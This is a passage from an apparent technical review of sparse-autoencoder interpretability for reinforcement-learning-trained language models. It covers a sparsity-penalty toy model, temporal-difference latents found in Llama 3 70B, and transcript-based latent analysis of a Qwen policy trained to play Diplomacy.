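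They examined the remaining latents using a language model, which wrote texts without reasoning that still activated a latent and paraphrased reasoning texts so that the meaning stayed the same but the latent no longer activated. No latent they examined passed all the tests. These tests show whether a match requires reasoning, rather than whether it requires training, as the random baselines for dictionaries do.

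Ma and colleagues explain the pattern with a simplified model of the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation during reasoning is

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that is always the same, such as a common word. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning. It is random, has an average squared length of 1 and spreads evenly over $n$ directions perpendicular to each other and to $v_1$. The dictionary contains all these directions, so it could reconstruct $h$ exactly. But the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets those smaller than $\lambda/2$ to zero. The cue has one large coefficient, while the varying part has many small ones, typically of size $b/\sqrt{n}$.

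The table shows what survives for $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, as a share of each part's original squared length.

| Directions in the varying part | Cue that survives | Varying part that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 42% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% |
| 64 | 56% | 1.2% |

Ma and colleagues prove that the surviving share of the varying part falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, and give a similar result for TopK. The rest ends up in the residual. If reinforcement learning changes both the words a policy uses most and its varied reasoning, a dictionary could therefore show the change in words clearly but miss almost all of the change in reasoning.

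The result depends on every piece of reasoning in the model using all $n$ directions a little. If each piece instead used a single direction at full strength, 56% of the reasoning would survive, the same share as for the cue, for any $n$. Sparse dictionaries rest on the assumption that features behave in this second way. The theorem therefore shows what happens if reasoning violates that assumption, but not that it does, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their experiments.

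Ma and colleagues also set a strict standard for a reasoning latent. A latent for "wait" would fail even if it helped the model start checking its work, because it would also respond to the word in other texts. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that words and reasoning often go together. Their results show that a difference in activity is not enough evidence to label a latent, but an intervention might still show that the latent affects the model's reasoning. Du and colleagues have some evidence of this kind for their arithmetic latents, since switching them off harmed arithmetic but hardly affected answers to general-knowledge questions.

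### Value signals without training on reward

Finding a variable from reinforcement learning theory inside a trained policy may not be strong evidence that the reward put it there, as *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) suggests. The paper studied Llama 3 70B, which it describes as trained only to predict the next token, while the model played simple games described in its prompt. The model's weights stayed fixed, so any learning took place in context.

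In the first game, the model chose left or right twice per episode and received a reward at the end. It played 30 episodes in a row, with random choices in the first seven, and often found the best strategy. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return $Q(s, a)$ of each action in each state, described its choices better than a rule that considers only immediate rewards. The method updates its estimates with the temporal-difference error:

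$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a factor that discounts later rewards. The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected.

Demircan and colleagues fitted an SAE to each of the model's 80 blocks and found latents that correlated with $Q$ and latents that correlated with $\delta$. The best latent for $\delta$ in the first game, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounts for about a third of the variance in the error. A search over so many latents will always find some correlation, but interventions support the match. When they ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction with this latent switched off, it earned less and its choices resembled Q-learning less. When they instead switched off the latent that correlated least with $\delta$, the model's choices fitted Q-learning as well as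 before. This second condition is close to a substitution test, and it suggests that the reconstruction itself preserved the behaviour.

In another task, the model predicted the moves of Q-learning agents on a 5 × 5 grid. Switching off four latents that each correlated with $\delta$ at 0.75 or higher clearly worsened its predictions, while switching off four unrelated latents made little difference.

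These results are encouraging for sparse dictionaries because they link single latents to continuous quantities that the model apparently uses. They also show that a latent for value or temporal-difference error in a policy trained by reinforcement learning need not come from that training. A researcher would have to look for the same latent in the earlier model, on the same texts, before attributing it to reinforcement learning.

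### Dictionaries that read a policy's transcripts

Some studies apply an SAE to the text a policy writes instead of to its activations. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-235B-A22B with GRPO to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. They then gave the game transcripts to a different model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma with a published SAE of about 262,000 latents, and looked for latents whose activity on the policy's text changed over 25 training steps.

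The method revealed changes in behaviour that would not be visible from a score. For example, the policy adopted the persona of Napoleon and switched languages mid-conversation. Yan and colleagues grouped related latents into hypotheses about such changes and tested whether each hypothesis helped language models tell early transcripts from late ones. Of the hypotheses based on grouped latents, 26 of 29 helped, compared with 9 of 20 based on single latents. In a test with people, however, many of the hypotheses were unhelpful or even harmful.

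All these latents describe Gemma's activations as it processes the text. They contain no information about how Qwen represents its plans, because two policies that produce the same text through different internal computations would get identical codes. Even a perfect reconstruction of Gemma's activations would not show that a sparse dictionary adequately describes the policy's activations.

The approach could still serve as a control for studies of a policy's own activations. An unrelated model is given only the transcripts, and if one of its latents rises over the policy's training as much as the policy's latent does, the change is visible in the text. The policy's latent may then be tracking only the words, as many of the supposed reasoning latents did.
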